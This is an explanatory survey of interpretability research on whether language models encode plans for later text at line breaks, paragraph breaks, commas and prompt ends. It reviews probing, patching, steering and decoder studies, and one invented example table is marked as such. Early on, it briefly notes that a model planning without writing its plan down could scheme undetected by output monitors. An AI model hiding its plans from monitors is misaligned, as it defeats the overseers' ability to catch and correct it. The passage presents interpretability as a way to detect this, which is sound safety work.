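# Do language models plan ahead at line, sentence and paragraph breaks?

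## What would it mean for a model to plan at a line or paragraph break?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a special character such as a line break. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

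This procedure doesn't require a model to decide how a sentence will end before it writes the start. But researchers have found signs of later text in the numbers that a model computes early on. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the second rhyme of a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, back to the newline that ends the first line. Newlines, double newlines, full stops and section markers are boundary tokens, which end or separate units of text. They seem a natural place for lookahead because one unit is complete and the next has not begun. But lookahead may also happen throughout the text, and boundary tokens may stand out mainly because researchers have looked there.

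Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. Knowing which positions to watch could help someone catch such a plan early.

### How a later token reads an earlier one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. In Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 8,192 entries and 80 layers add to it in turn.

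The layers contain two kinds of component. Feed-forward components, or MLPs, process each position separately, while attention components move information between positions. Each attention component consists of many heads that run in parallel. A head first computes a value vector, *v_j = W_V x_j*, from the residual stream *x* at each position *j*. For the current position *i*, it then computes a weighted sum of those vectors, *r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j*, where the weights *A_ij* add up to one and measure how much position *i* attends to position *j*. Finally, it adds *W_O r_i* to the residual stream at *i*. In a language model, *j* can never come after *i*, so information only moves forward through the text.

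A head can therefore fetch results that earlier layers computed at an earlier position. Suppose by layer 20 the vector at a newline encodes that the next line should end in "-ight". Ten tokens later, a head in layer 21 can read this from the newline, or it can get the sound directly from the last word of the first line. Every transformer allows both routes, and much of the disagreement about newlines is over which one a given model uses.

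### Four ways to look inside

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, here later text, from activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies the residual stream vector **h** by a matrix, adds a constant vector and converts the result into probabilities (softmax(*W***h** + **b**)). They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others to see whether the word that would end the second line could already be read from the activations. Success on unseen text shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this limit by probing models trained on a main dataset and on a control dataset and finding similar accuracy in both. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues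 (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treats conclusions drawn from the mere presence of information with caution.

Probe scores can mislead in either direction. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that identifies grammatical categories with 85% accuracy but may actually be detecting which word is present. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that score from the original. Without this check, six results in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have counted as successful readings. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen place.

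In activation patching, researchers replace an activation in one run of a model with the same activation from another run and see whether the output changes accordingly. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference in this context. If nothing changes, the information may be elsewhere, or the model may have another way to obtain it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and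 of corrupted input could change the conclusions, and gave tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range of behaviour.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations during generation to push the output towards some property. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) compute one by taking the mean activation at a token such as the newline over many lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtracting the mean over lines that rhyme with "sick". They then multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at that one token. If the next line ends in "rain", the model can act on rhyme information at that position. It is less certain that the model normally does this, because the added vector can be stronger than anything the model would produce there unaided.

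Transcoder features allow a finer-grained analysis. Individual neurons in an MLP tend to respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using a much longer vector **z**, in which nearly all entries are zero on any given text. It computes **z** = *f*(*W*_enc **h** + **b**_enc) from the MLP's input **h**, then reconstructs the output as *W*_dec **z** + **b**_dec. Each entry of **z** is a feature, which researchers label by examining the texts on which it is most active. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers can raise a feature, such as one labeled "accountant", or set it to zero to test whether it affects the words that follow. The label remains a human interpretation, and the reconstruction is imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues treat the diagrams they draw from such features as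 hypotheses until an intervention in the original model confirms them, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What counts as planning

Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to call something "planning". *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a generous test, under which a model plans at a given scale if one can decode content of that scale from its activations before the model writes it. The paper acknowledges that a complex probe may infer a plan that is not there, and that failing to decode a plan does not rule one out.

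Hanna and Ameisen think this is too loose, because a probe could predict many future tokens from a model that endlessly wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though the task needs no plan. They require two causal conditions instead. In forward planning, an early internal representation causes the model to write a particular word or topic later. In backward planning, the model chooses the words in between so that they lead up to the planned word. Their standard example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". A representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" rather than "a" meets the backward condition. By contrast, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" present at "Texas" might well meet the forward condition by causing "Austin" later, but it would hardly be the reason the model writes "is", which would follow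 anyway.

Maar and colleagues define "forward planning" slightly differently, as creating a representation that encodes the goal. They call planning successful only if that representation affects the goal word and the words in between make the goal more likely. So a result may count as forward planning in one paper but not in the other. The causal sense is more useful for breaks, because there is already a separate term for merely being able to read later text from a representation.

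The two senses can differ in practice. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well in some models. In Llama-3 8B, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, reached 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model wrote the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually it still wrote the original one. The choice may also depend on information at other positions, which the swap left unchanged. Even so, the probe score was a poor guide to the effect of changing the activations.

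### Readable, used, concentrated

Three claims about breaks are easy to confuse. The weakest is that information about later text can be decoded from the model's activations at a break, which a well-controlled probe can establish. A stronger claim is that the model uses that information, which takes an intervention to show. A token position is a planning site if changing its activations changes later text in a predictable way, but decodable information alone doesn't make it one. The strongest claim is that lookahead is concentrated at breaks, and supporting it requires measurements at other positions too.

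The term "planning site" also has to refer to an exact token. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He found a single position where adding a rhyme feature changed the rhyme, and first called it the planning site. A revised version corrected this, stating that the effective position was the final token of the prompt, close to the rhyme itself, and that interventions at the newline between the lines had no effect. He had reproduced the sharp dependence on position, but at a different position from the one in Claude.

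Showing concentration requires comparing the break with non-boundary tokens at the same distance from the target text, because distance alone has a large effect. When Ma and Rui probed ordinary text for the token *k* places ahead, accuracy fell steadily as *k* grew, and at eight places it was no better than a guess from overall token frequencies. A double newline sits right before the next paragraph, while a word halfway through the previous paragraph may be fifty tokens away from it. If the next topic is easier to read at the double newline than at that word, the cause could be the break or just the shorter distance.

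Interventions have a similar problem. Hanna and Ameisen note that their method, which replaces every layer's activations at the last token before new text, guarantees that the next token will be the one from the other run. When that token is the first word of a new paragraph, it may lead the model to write about the other run's topic. Replacing the activations at an ordinary word also determines the next token, so a matched comparison between breaks and ordinary words shows how much of the effect is specific to the break.

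In this invented example, with made-up numbers, a model writes short answers on one subject and then moves to a second, which it chooses itself from volcanoes, bridges, bees and opera. In some answers, the second subject opens a new paragraph, and its name comes ten tokens after the double newline. In others, the model reaches it in the middle of a long sentence with no punctuation nearby. Researchers use a probe to predict the second subject at various positions, with 1,000 test answers for each position. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also patch each position 100 times with activations from an answer that went on to a different subject, and count how often the model switches to that subject.

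| Position (invented data) | Probe accuracy | Switches after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Double newline, 10 tokens before the subject's name | 70% | 12 of 100 |
| Ordinary word, 40 tokens before it | 35% | 3 of 100 |
| Ordinary word, 10 tokens before it | 66% | 10 of 100 |

The 70% accuracy shows that the subject is readable at the break. If patching in activations from an unrelated sentence produces the same switch in only 2 of 100 trials, the 12 switches suggest that the model uses something it holds at the break, though the swap did not cause the switch in the other 88 trials. The break has double the accuracy and four times the switches of the word 40 tokens away, but most of that advantage disappears when it is compared with the word ten tokens away. The gap in switches is then two points, with a standard error of about 4.4 points given 100 trials at each position. These data would support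 readability and some use, but would give no good reason to believe in concentration. If the word ten tokens away had instead scored 30% and 2 switches, the same figures at the break would have been strong evidence for concentration.

### Four jobs for a boundary token

A line or paragraph break may matter to a model for reasons other than holding a plan. If the activations at the break do hold a plan, replacing them with those from a break in another text should make the continuation more like what followed in that other text.

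The vector at a break could also hold separator storage, which is information about the text that just ended, kept at the boundary token for the model to use later. This complicates probing, because a summary of earlier text often predicts later text fairly well. If the vector at a paragraph break encodes that the last paragraph described an eruption, a probe can predict that ash clouds come next, even though nothing at the break specifies the next paragraph. Distinguishing storage from planning requires texts with the same past and different continuations.

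The token may instead work as an address, a recognisable mark that lets attention heads at later tokens find the right place. Hanna and Ameisen found something like this in Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Features at the end of a couplet's first line mark it as a line ending, and heads near the end of the second line use that mark to locate the rhyme and bring it forward. When these features were strongly suppressed, models above the smallest size rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly. Interventions can help distinguish an address from a plan, because damaging an address makes the lookup fail, while changing a plan should produce a different, predictable rhyme.

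The last job is to absorb spare attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch must still put its weight somewhere. An attention sink is a token that gets a large share of attention even though its content contributes little to the output. A newline acting as a sink can look like the most important token on a map of attention weights, but swapping its content should leave the text almost unchanged.

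One token may do several of these jobs at once, with different heads or in different layers, or it may do none of them. Ma and Rui raise the possibility that a newline merely picks up rhyme information by attending to the word before it, and that no later computation uses it. A probe would still find the rhyme information at the newline.

### The newline is not the same token in every model

A further difficulty is that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, handle breaks differently. When a first line ends with "a sudden sense of fright," and a newline, Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, treats the comma and newline as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them into one. The rhyme word is therefore two positions before the newline in Gemma 3 and one position before it in the other two families. Llama 3 also merges a full stop with the double newline after it,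 so Pochinkov and colleagues, who had used Llama 3.2 3B for most of their work, used Gemma 2 9B to examine the full stop and the paragraph break separately.

How a model tokenizes a break affects what an experiment can show. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui could patch the comma on its own and found almost no effect, so they could attribute the effect they saw to the newline. That check is impossible on the same line in Qwen3 or Llama 3, where the comma and newline share a single vector. At the end of a paragraph in Llama 3, any record of the last sentence and any plan for the next paragraph would also have to share one position. Llama 3 uses different tokens to end a line with a comma and a paragraph with a full stop, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Distances also shift by a token between tokenizers, which matters little over a paragraph but more over a line of verse, where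 the rhyme comes on average only eight tokens after the break. When two models give different results "at the newline", part of the difference may therefore come from the token rather than from how far ahead either model plans.

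## How far ahead does a model look at ordinary tokens and at the end of a prompt?

Some later text can be read from a model's activations at almost any token, for reasons that have little to do with planning. When a model is about to continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", it is already almost certain to produce "York" next. A break is special only if more later text can be read there than at the ordinary tokens around it.

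The Madison Square Garden example comes from *Future Lens*, an early attempt to measure this kind of lookahead. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the vector at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and tried to recover the tokens that the model would write next. Their best method copied the vector into a second run of the model, at the end of a ten-token prefix optimised to bring out this information. At the best layers, which were in the middle of the model, the second run predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was 20.1% accurate.

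These figures probably overstate the lookahead in ordinary text. The second run received the correct next token before predicting the one after, so it only had to supply "York" after seeing "New". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even among these, the method worked best where the text was most predictable. Its accuracy was 95% where the model gave its next token a probability above 90%, and 26% where that probability was below 30%. In their test on general text, Ma and Rui found no useful information about the token eight positions ahead.

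### Preparation or by-product?

A vector could hold information about later tokens for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help it predict the next token but will help it later. Breadcrumbs are features that help with the next token and happen to be useful later as well. Suppose a line of verse ends in "fright". Working out that the word rhymes with "night" would be pre-caching, because it does not help predict the newline that follows. Working out that the poem is about a haunted house would be a breadcrumb, because it helps predict both the next word and a word ten tokens later.

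Training can produce pre-caching because it reduces the total loss, ℓ = Σ_j ℓ_j, which sums the prediction errors at every position *j*. Later positions read from earlier ones through attention, so the computation at position *i* affects ℓ_i and also every ℓ_j with *j* > *i*. In what they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions. A myopic model can still read earlier vectors, so it can follow breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward it for preparing those vectors for later use. The "myopia gap", the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

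The first test was an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers *x_n*, each with a random switch *z_n* that is on with probability *p*. When the switch is off, the correct output is *x_n*. When it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10*x_n*) at position *n* doesn't help with the output there, but it leaves much less to compute if a switch comes on within the next ten steps. Two-layer transformers with ordinary training learned to do this, and a linear probe could read sin(10*x_n*) at position *n* after the first layer. With *p* = 0.01, the ordinary model had a loss of 0.096 and the myopic model 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. At that setting, the model never needs about 90% of the values it prepares (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so even a small chance of later use was enough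 to teach pre-caching.

The gap was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with the GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, while a model that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a sequence, where there was little earlier text to use, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

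To test whether preparing for later tokens makes next-token prediction worse, Wu and colleagues trained a further model only to predict the next token, using the frozen ordinary model's computation at earlier positions. Its loss was 3.26, only slightly lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later positions reduced the ordinary model's accuracy very little. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the lookahead in small language models.

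Larger models seem to pre-cache more. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap widened as size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size in the study. The study started from ordinary pretrained models, so part of the gap may come from adapting to a new training rule. Still, the GPT-2 result may not hold for today's much larger models.

The myopia gap is also an average, so it does not show where in the text the preparation happens. A small gap could come from a little pre-caching at every token or from a lot at a few newlines. Sequences of 64 tokens also have little room for paragraph structure. On a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found evidence that pre-caching explains the useful computation models do on filler tokens, which carry no information of their own. This suggests that tokens with little content can be useful for preparation.

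### The horizon depends on the task

How far ahead a model computes also depends on what it has to write. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks with a method that avoids probes, because a probe may learn to solve a task that the model itself has not solved. They trained a compression network to turn a large block of activations into a single code from a fixed list. One code summarised the model's computation over the whole text so far, in every layer but the last. Another summarised the final-layer vector at a later position, which determines the model's choice of token there. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

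*I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]*

This measure is zero if the two codes are independent, and it rises the more one code narrows down the other. The compression discards detail, so the absolute values mean little. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each value by the largest in the same experiment and compared values only within experiments.

In one task, a small GPT-style model continued strings from an artificial grammar, each cut at a random point between 8 and 24 tokens in. The earlier computation was most informative about the first new token. By the tenth, the mutual information had fallen to roughly a fifth of its starting value. Local rules decide much of what can come next in such strings, so the model has little to gain from working further ahead.

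The result was different for path-finding, where the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. A model can't reliably choose the first step of such a route without some idea of where it leads. On four-node routes, the computation over the prompt carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, where there is less uncertainty. On six-node routes, the information stayed fairly high across all four intermediate nodes instead of declining steadily as it did in the grammar task.

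Each graph contained two correct routes and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model with standard training solved a short graph, its earlier computation shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not write as with the decoy. On long graphs the ratio was 1.45. The prompt included the connections of all three routes, so the model had evidently worked out something about which ones reached the goal. Activations can therefore hold a good deal of information about text that the model never writes, and a continuation read from them may be only one option, not the one the model has settled on.

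The two tasks also differed in where the earlier text ended. The grammar strings stopped at a random token, whereas the graph prompts ended with a colon after a complete question. The need to look ahead more naturally explains the longer horizon, particularly given the peak at the second node, but the boundary may also have contributed. It's also unclear whether the information was at the colon, because the code covered every position in the prompt.

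For ordinary web text, the researchers divided the preceding tokens into blocks of 16. The most recent block shared the most information with the model's next choices, and most of the information it shared with the very next token came from the last position. A matched comparison between breaks and ordinary words has to remove this effect of distance.

### Commas in a generated list

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) directly compares separators with the items they separate. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write comma-separated lists of 60 guesses at the heights of randomly chosen British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists, each starting from a different height. The researchers then fitted regressions to predict later numbers from the activations at earlier tokens.

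At the commas, information about upcoming numbers appeared from the early layers onwards. At the numbers, the early and middle layers mostly reflected the number just written, and information about later ones appeared only in the later layers. This difference concerns the layer where lookahead begins more than how far ahead it reaches. One plausible reason for it is that a comma has almost no content to process, so the early layers are free to process what comes next. If so, newlines and full stops might show the same pattern. However, the difference could also arise because the comma is one token closer to the next number, since predictability fell steeply with distance in both models.

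Predictability also rose as the lists grew longer. For the third number after a comma, the share of variance explained by the regression rose to nearly 80% in Llama and close to 100% in Qwen. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's own text building up in the context. They suggest that a human-written prompt leaves open which continuation fits, so the model's early plans rely on general expectations and then shift, becoming more stable as it generates more text.

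Later items in the lists may have been easy to predict without any plan. The models always chose their most probable token, and under that rule a list of supposedly random heights can drift into a repeating pattern, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. The instruction to guess a new random person each time does not prevent this. The reported fit is also probably inflated, because the regression for each comma position could draw on several thousand activation values to fit just 69 lists. The researchers report how well it fitted those lists, not how well it predicted new ones. They name free text as the main untested case.

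### What can be read at the end of a prompt

The end of a prompt is also a boundary, and special tokens often mark where the user's turn stops and the model's begins. At this point the model has processed the whole request but written nothing. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on activations at this point to predict properties of the entire response, including its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, and the option chosen in a multiple-choice question. Two other probes predicted whether the model's answer would be correct and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

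The researchers asked for an explanation before the multiple-choice answer and discarded stories in which the animal appeared within the first two words, so that the first word would not reveal the result. Their probes were small networks with one hidden layer. For response length, this table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual length, where 1 means the probe ordered all responses correctly.

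| Model family | Chat version, same dataset | Chat version, new dataset | Base version, same dataset | Base version, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

So probes can predict a response's length long before it ends, although the drop on a new dataset suggests that they relied partly on features of the original prompts. Dong and colleagues argue that models acquire such structural plans largely through fine-tuning. The results for length fit this, but those for reasoning steps are less clear, since the base version of Qwen2 scored 0.84 and the chat version 0.82. The chat models received a request in their usual chat format, while the base models saw several worked examples and then a cue such as "A:". Because the prompts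 differed, comparing the two kinds of model can't show whether the special tokens at the end of a chat prompt are good places for lookahead.

These long horizons are not directly comparable with the short ones for ordinary tokens. Pal and colleagues tried to recover exact tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, while the story probe distinguished between only four animals. A coarse property may be predictable hundreds of tokens ahead even if no particular word is.

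Dong and colleagues compared the end of the prompt with positions inside the response. Probe accuracy for the animal and for answer correctness started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. If only distance mattered, accuracy would rise steadily, because the middle of a story is closer to the animal than the prompt is. The fall may mean that the end of the prompt carries more information. But it could also come from the training data, which the researchers had expanded with responses cut off several tokens before the key information. If most of these cuts were close to the animal, the probes would have had the least training on the middle.

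The *False First Steps* experiments suggest the opposite. When Yan and colleagues gave Llama 64 random samples from a distribution with a mean of 10 and asked it to continue, its first number averaged about −2. When it continued from its own earlier samples instead, the average was about 9. The effect was much weaker in Qwen. If a model starts from a poor guess and corrects it as it writes, activations at the end of the prompt should predict the later text poorly. But sampling numbers is very different from writing a story, and this experiment measured only outputs.

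Researchers have studied response length because models are bad at keeping to a requested word count. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained models to do this better, then probed Qwen2.5-7B for the final length of its response. They found almost no signal in the shallow layers and a sharp rise around layer 10, both before and after this training. This broadly agrees with Dong and colleagues, whose probes for length did best in the middle layers, but Zhang and colleagues probed the first token of the response, one step after the boundary.

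Their probe was most accurate on the model with the new training, which they interpret as better planning. But if the test prompts stated a target length, as the training prompts did, the probe could simply detect that length, and its predictions would improve once the model began to obey the request. They also trained models only to count the words in finished text. This barely changed how well the models kept to a limit, which suggests that knowledge of length may matter little by itself. On a 100-point scale, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7.

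### Does the prompt already give the answer away?

Hanna and Ameisen's swap experiment counts against treating the story result as a plan. Replacing the activations at the last prompt token changed the animal at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The animal changed more often in Llama-3 8B, the only model Dong and colleagues also tested, than in the Qwen3 models, but still not often.

They also looked at the stories themselves. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals could be small and curious, so nothing in the sentence points specifically to a fox. This is good evidence against backward planning, but weaker evidence against an early choice of animal, since a model could choose a fox at the start and still describe it in general terms.

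A more serious problem is that the prompt alone may be enough to predict the response. Dong and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, so each prompt determined every property of its response. A probe can therefore predict those properties from information about the prompt, without detecting any choice by the model. If stories that begin beside a pond usually go on to feature a duck, a probe that detects the pond will predict the duck. Similarly, a probe for reasoning steps may be measuring how hard the maths problem is. Success on a new dataset doesn't rule this out, because its prompts also include ponds and hard problems.

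If a model with random sampling answers the same prompt a hundred times and writes about a duck in sixty stories and a frog in forty, the activations at the end of the prompt are identical every time. They may encode the 60:40 odds, but they can't encode which animal a given story will have, because that depends on later sampling. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully capture sampling and suggest training probes to predict such odds. A sharper test would pair prompts that have nearly the same content but lead the model to different animals. A probe that detects only shared content, such as a pond, would then fail to predict the animal, and swapping activations between the two prompts would show whether the model relies on anything else at that position.

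## What does a paragraph break reveal about the next paragraph?

When a model writes a paragraph break, the next paragraph often takes up a new subject, so the model must have some information about that subject by the time it writes the first word. Independent researcher Nicky Pochinkov and several groups of co-authors have tried to find out how much of the next paragraph one can recover from the break alone.

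*Modelling trajectories interim results*, an earlier attempt in the same line of research, did not use breaks. It gave a Mistral model 100 tokens of ordinary text, had it write 20 more, and then trained networks to predict the activations at the new tokens from those at the old ones. The results were disappointing, and the predictions hardly changed from one text to another.

### Moving a break into an empty context

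Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, used the model itself to decode the activations at a paragraph break. They prompted Gemma 2 9B to write about one topic and then another, generating 50 texts for each of 20 topic pairs. In each text, they saved the activations of every layer at the double newline between the two topics. Then they ran the same model on a prompt that contained only a start-of-text marker and a double newline, replaced the activations at that double newline with the saved ones, and generated a continuation. This prompt did not include the original request or the first paragraph, so information about the second topic could come only from the saved activations.

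A sentence-embedding model converted the new text and the original second paragraph into vectors. The cosine distance between the vectors, 1 − **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|), is 0 when they point the same way and about 1 for unrelated texts. The mean distance was 0.214 with the saved activations and 0.973 without them.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because moving every layer's activations also determines the next token, and the first word of a paragraph often names its topic. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also gave the empty prompt the first one or two tokens of the real paragraph. One token reduced the distance to 0.616 and two reduced it to 0.303. The saved activations still did better than two tokens by a statistically significant margin, but the researchers concluded that the first two tokens contain most of the information.

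They also tried dozens of harder topics informally, and the method often recovered only part of the topic. For "Alternative energy storage", the new texts were about alternative energy sources such as solar and wind, not storage. For recent findings in astrophysics, the texts were about advances in artificial intelligence.

In an unusual case, the topic was renewable energy sources and all three new texts opened with a disclaimer. Two of them then moved on to renewable energy, so the saved activations could influence text well beyond the next token. Even this doesn't require a plan for the paragraph, because later tokens can still attend to the double newline, where the prediction "Renewable" remains available. Once the model has written "Renewable", "energy sources" is a likely continuation.

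### Two decoders for a paragraph break

*ParaScopes*, the 2025 follow-up, used more varied text. Pochinkov and colleagues turned passages from educational web pages into writing prompts, each with a title and a short list of topics, and had Llama 3.2 3B write up to a million documents from them. They counted any text between two double newlines as a paragraph, so headings count as paragraphs, and the paper doesn't report results for them separately.

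The first decoder, Continuation ParaScope, repeats the 2024 procedure and needs no training. It inserts the residual stream from a double newline into an otherwise empty prompt, and Llama then generates up to 128 tokens.

The second, TAE ParaScope, uses a text autoencoder called SONAR. SONAR's encoder compresses a short text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into text. The researchers collected the 24 vectors that the attention and MLP components in the last 12 of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers added to the residual stream at the break. They rescaled every entry to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then joined the vectors into one long vector **r**. They trained a linear map **ŝ** = *W***r** + **b** on 100,000 paragraphs to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph. Each of the 24 vectors has 3,072 entries, so *W* contains about 75 million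 weights. SONAR's decoder then turned **ŝ** into text.

To put the scores in context, the researchers had Llama write from an empty prompt, which gives a lower bound. For the upper bound, they had it write the paragraph again from the full original context, which shows how much two attempts at the same paragraph differ through random sampling alone. For intermediate comparisons, they added the first *K* tokens of the real paragraph to an otherwise empty prompt, with *K* set to 1, 5 or 10. They excluded paragraphs where those tokens made up more than half of the text.

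The table shows the mean cosine similarity to the real paragraph, where higher is better. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged that the subject was at least in a related field, that the texts shared at least basic details, and that they shared details with some supporting facts. A dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject | Basic details | Supporting facts |
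|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| Trained decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full context, regenerated | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

The trained decoder was better at recovering the subject, and revealing even ten tokens led to a related subject only 51% of the time. The continuation decoder was less reliable but recovered more supporting facts when it worked. Encoding and decoding the real paragraph with SONAR gave a similarity of 0.94, so SONAR was not the main limit.

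In two sample outputs, the trained decoder stayed closer to the original paragraph's topic than the continuation decoder did. One original paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The trained decoder wrote about a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, while the continuation decoder produced a template for a conference report, with blanks for the year, place and field. Another original began "Understanding your migraine triggers". The trained decoder also wrote about migraine, while the continuation decoder kept the word "Understanding" but wrote about the importance of sleep.

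### What five tokens are worth

Pochinkov and colleagues describe these results as comparable to a limited lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens. The baseline measures an amount of information rather than a distance in the text. The activations at the break reveal about as much about the paragraph as its first five tokens would. That can be a lot if the paragraph opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers" and very little if it opens with "In the meantime, startups and".

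Revealed tokens also helped much more in the 2024 study than in *ParaScopes*. Under the same embedding model, two revealed tokens gave a similarity of about 0.70 in the 2024 study, whereas five gave only 0.44 in *ParaScopes*. The continuation method's score dropped from about 0.79 to 0.33. *ParaScopes* used a smaller model, which may explain part of that drop, but the 2024 paragraphs were evidently much easier to guess from their openings. The high scores in the 2024 study therefore reflect the texts as much as what Gemma computes at a break.

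### Guessing from the text before the break

The revealed tokens control for knowing how the paragraph starts, but not for knowing what came before it. Most documents in *ParaScopes* presumably stay on one subject, so separator storage could also explain the scores. For example, a decoder could produce a paragraph about migraine just from a record of several earlier paragraphs on the subject.

The trained decoder is especially open to this objection, because it can learn from 100,000 examples what kind of paragraph tends to follow what kind of text. It gets the general subject right in 76% of cases and supporting facts in only 3%, which fits that explanation. The same scores would also fit a model that has planned the subject but not yet the details. One could test between these explanations by training the same map on an embedding of the text before the break and measuring how much better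 it does with the activations.

A second useful control, which *ParaScopes* does not report, would be probing a model with random weights. In *Modelling trajectories interim results*, probes identified the genre of a passage with an F1 score of up to 98%, but probes on a randomly initialised copy of the model came surprisingly close. The team concluded that their probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

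The texts with two unrelated topics avoid part of the problem, because a paragraph about one topic gives little help in guessing the other. But the prompt already gives both topics and their order, so at the break the model only has to look up the next one. The activations there would then reveal the topic of the next paragraph without the model having planned anything.

### When the next topic appears

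Texts with two topics can show when the second topic becomes readable. Pochinkov and colleagues applied the continuation decoder to Gemma 2 9B at each position from ten tokens before the double newline to ten tokens after it. They generated 64 continuations per position and compared them with the real paragraphs.

In one text, a paragraph about blockchain was followed by one about ancient Mayan architecture. Similarity to the second paragraph was 0.05–0.15 before the break, 0.50–0.60 at the double newline and 0.70–0.80 after it. Over 20 pairs of topics, the corresponding averages were 0.12, 0.48 and 0.65. The second topic became prominent only at the double newline, which is a separate token from the full stop in Gemma 2.

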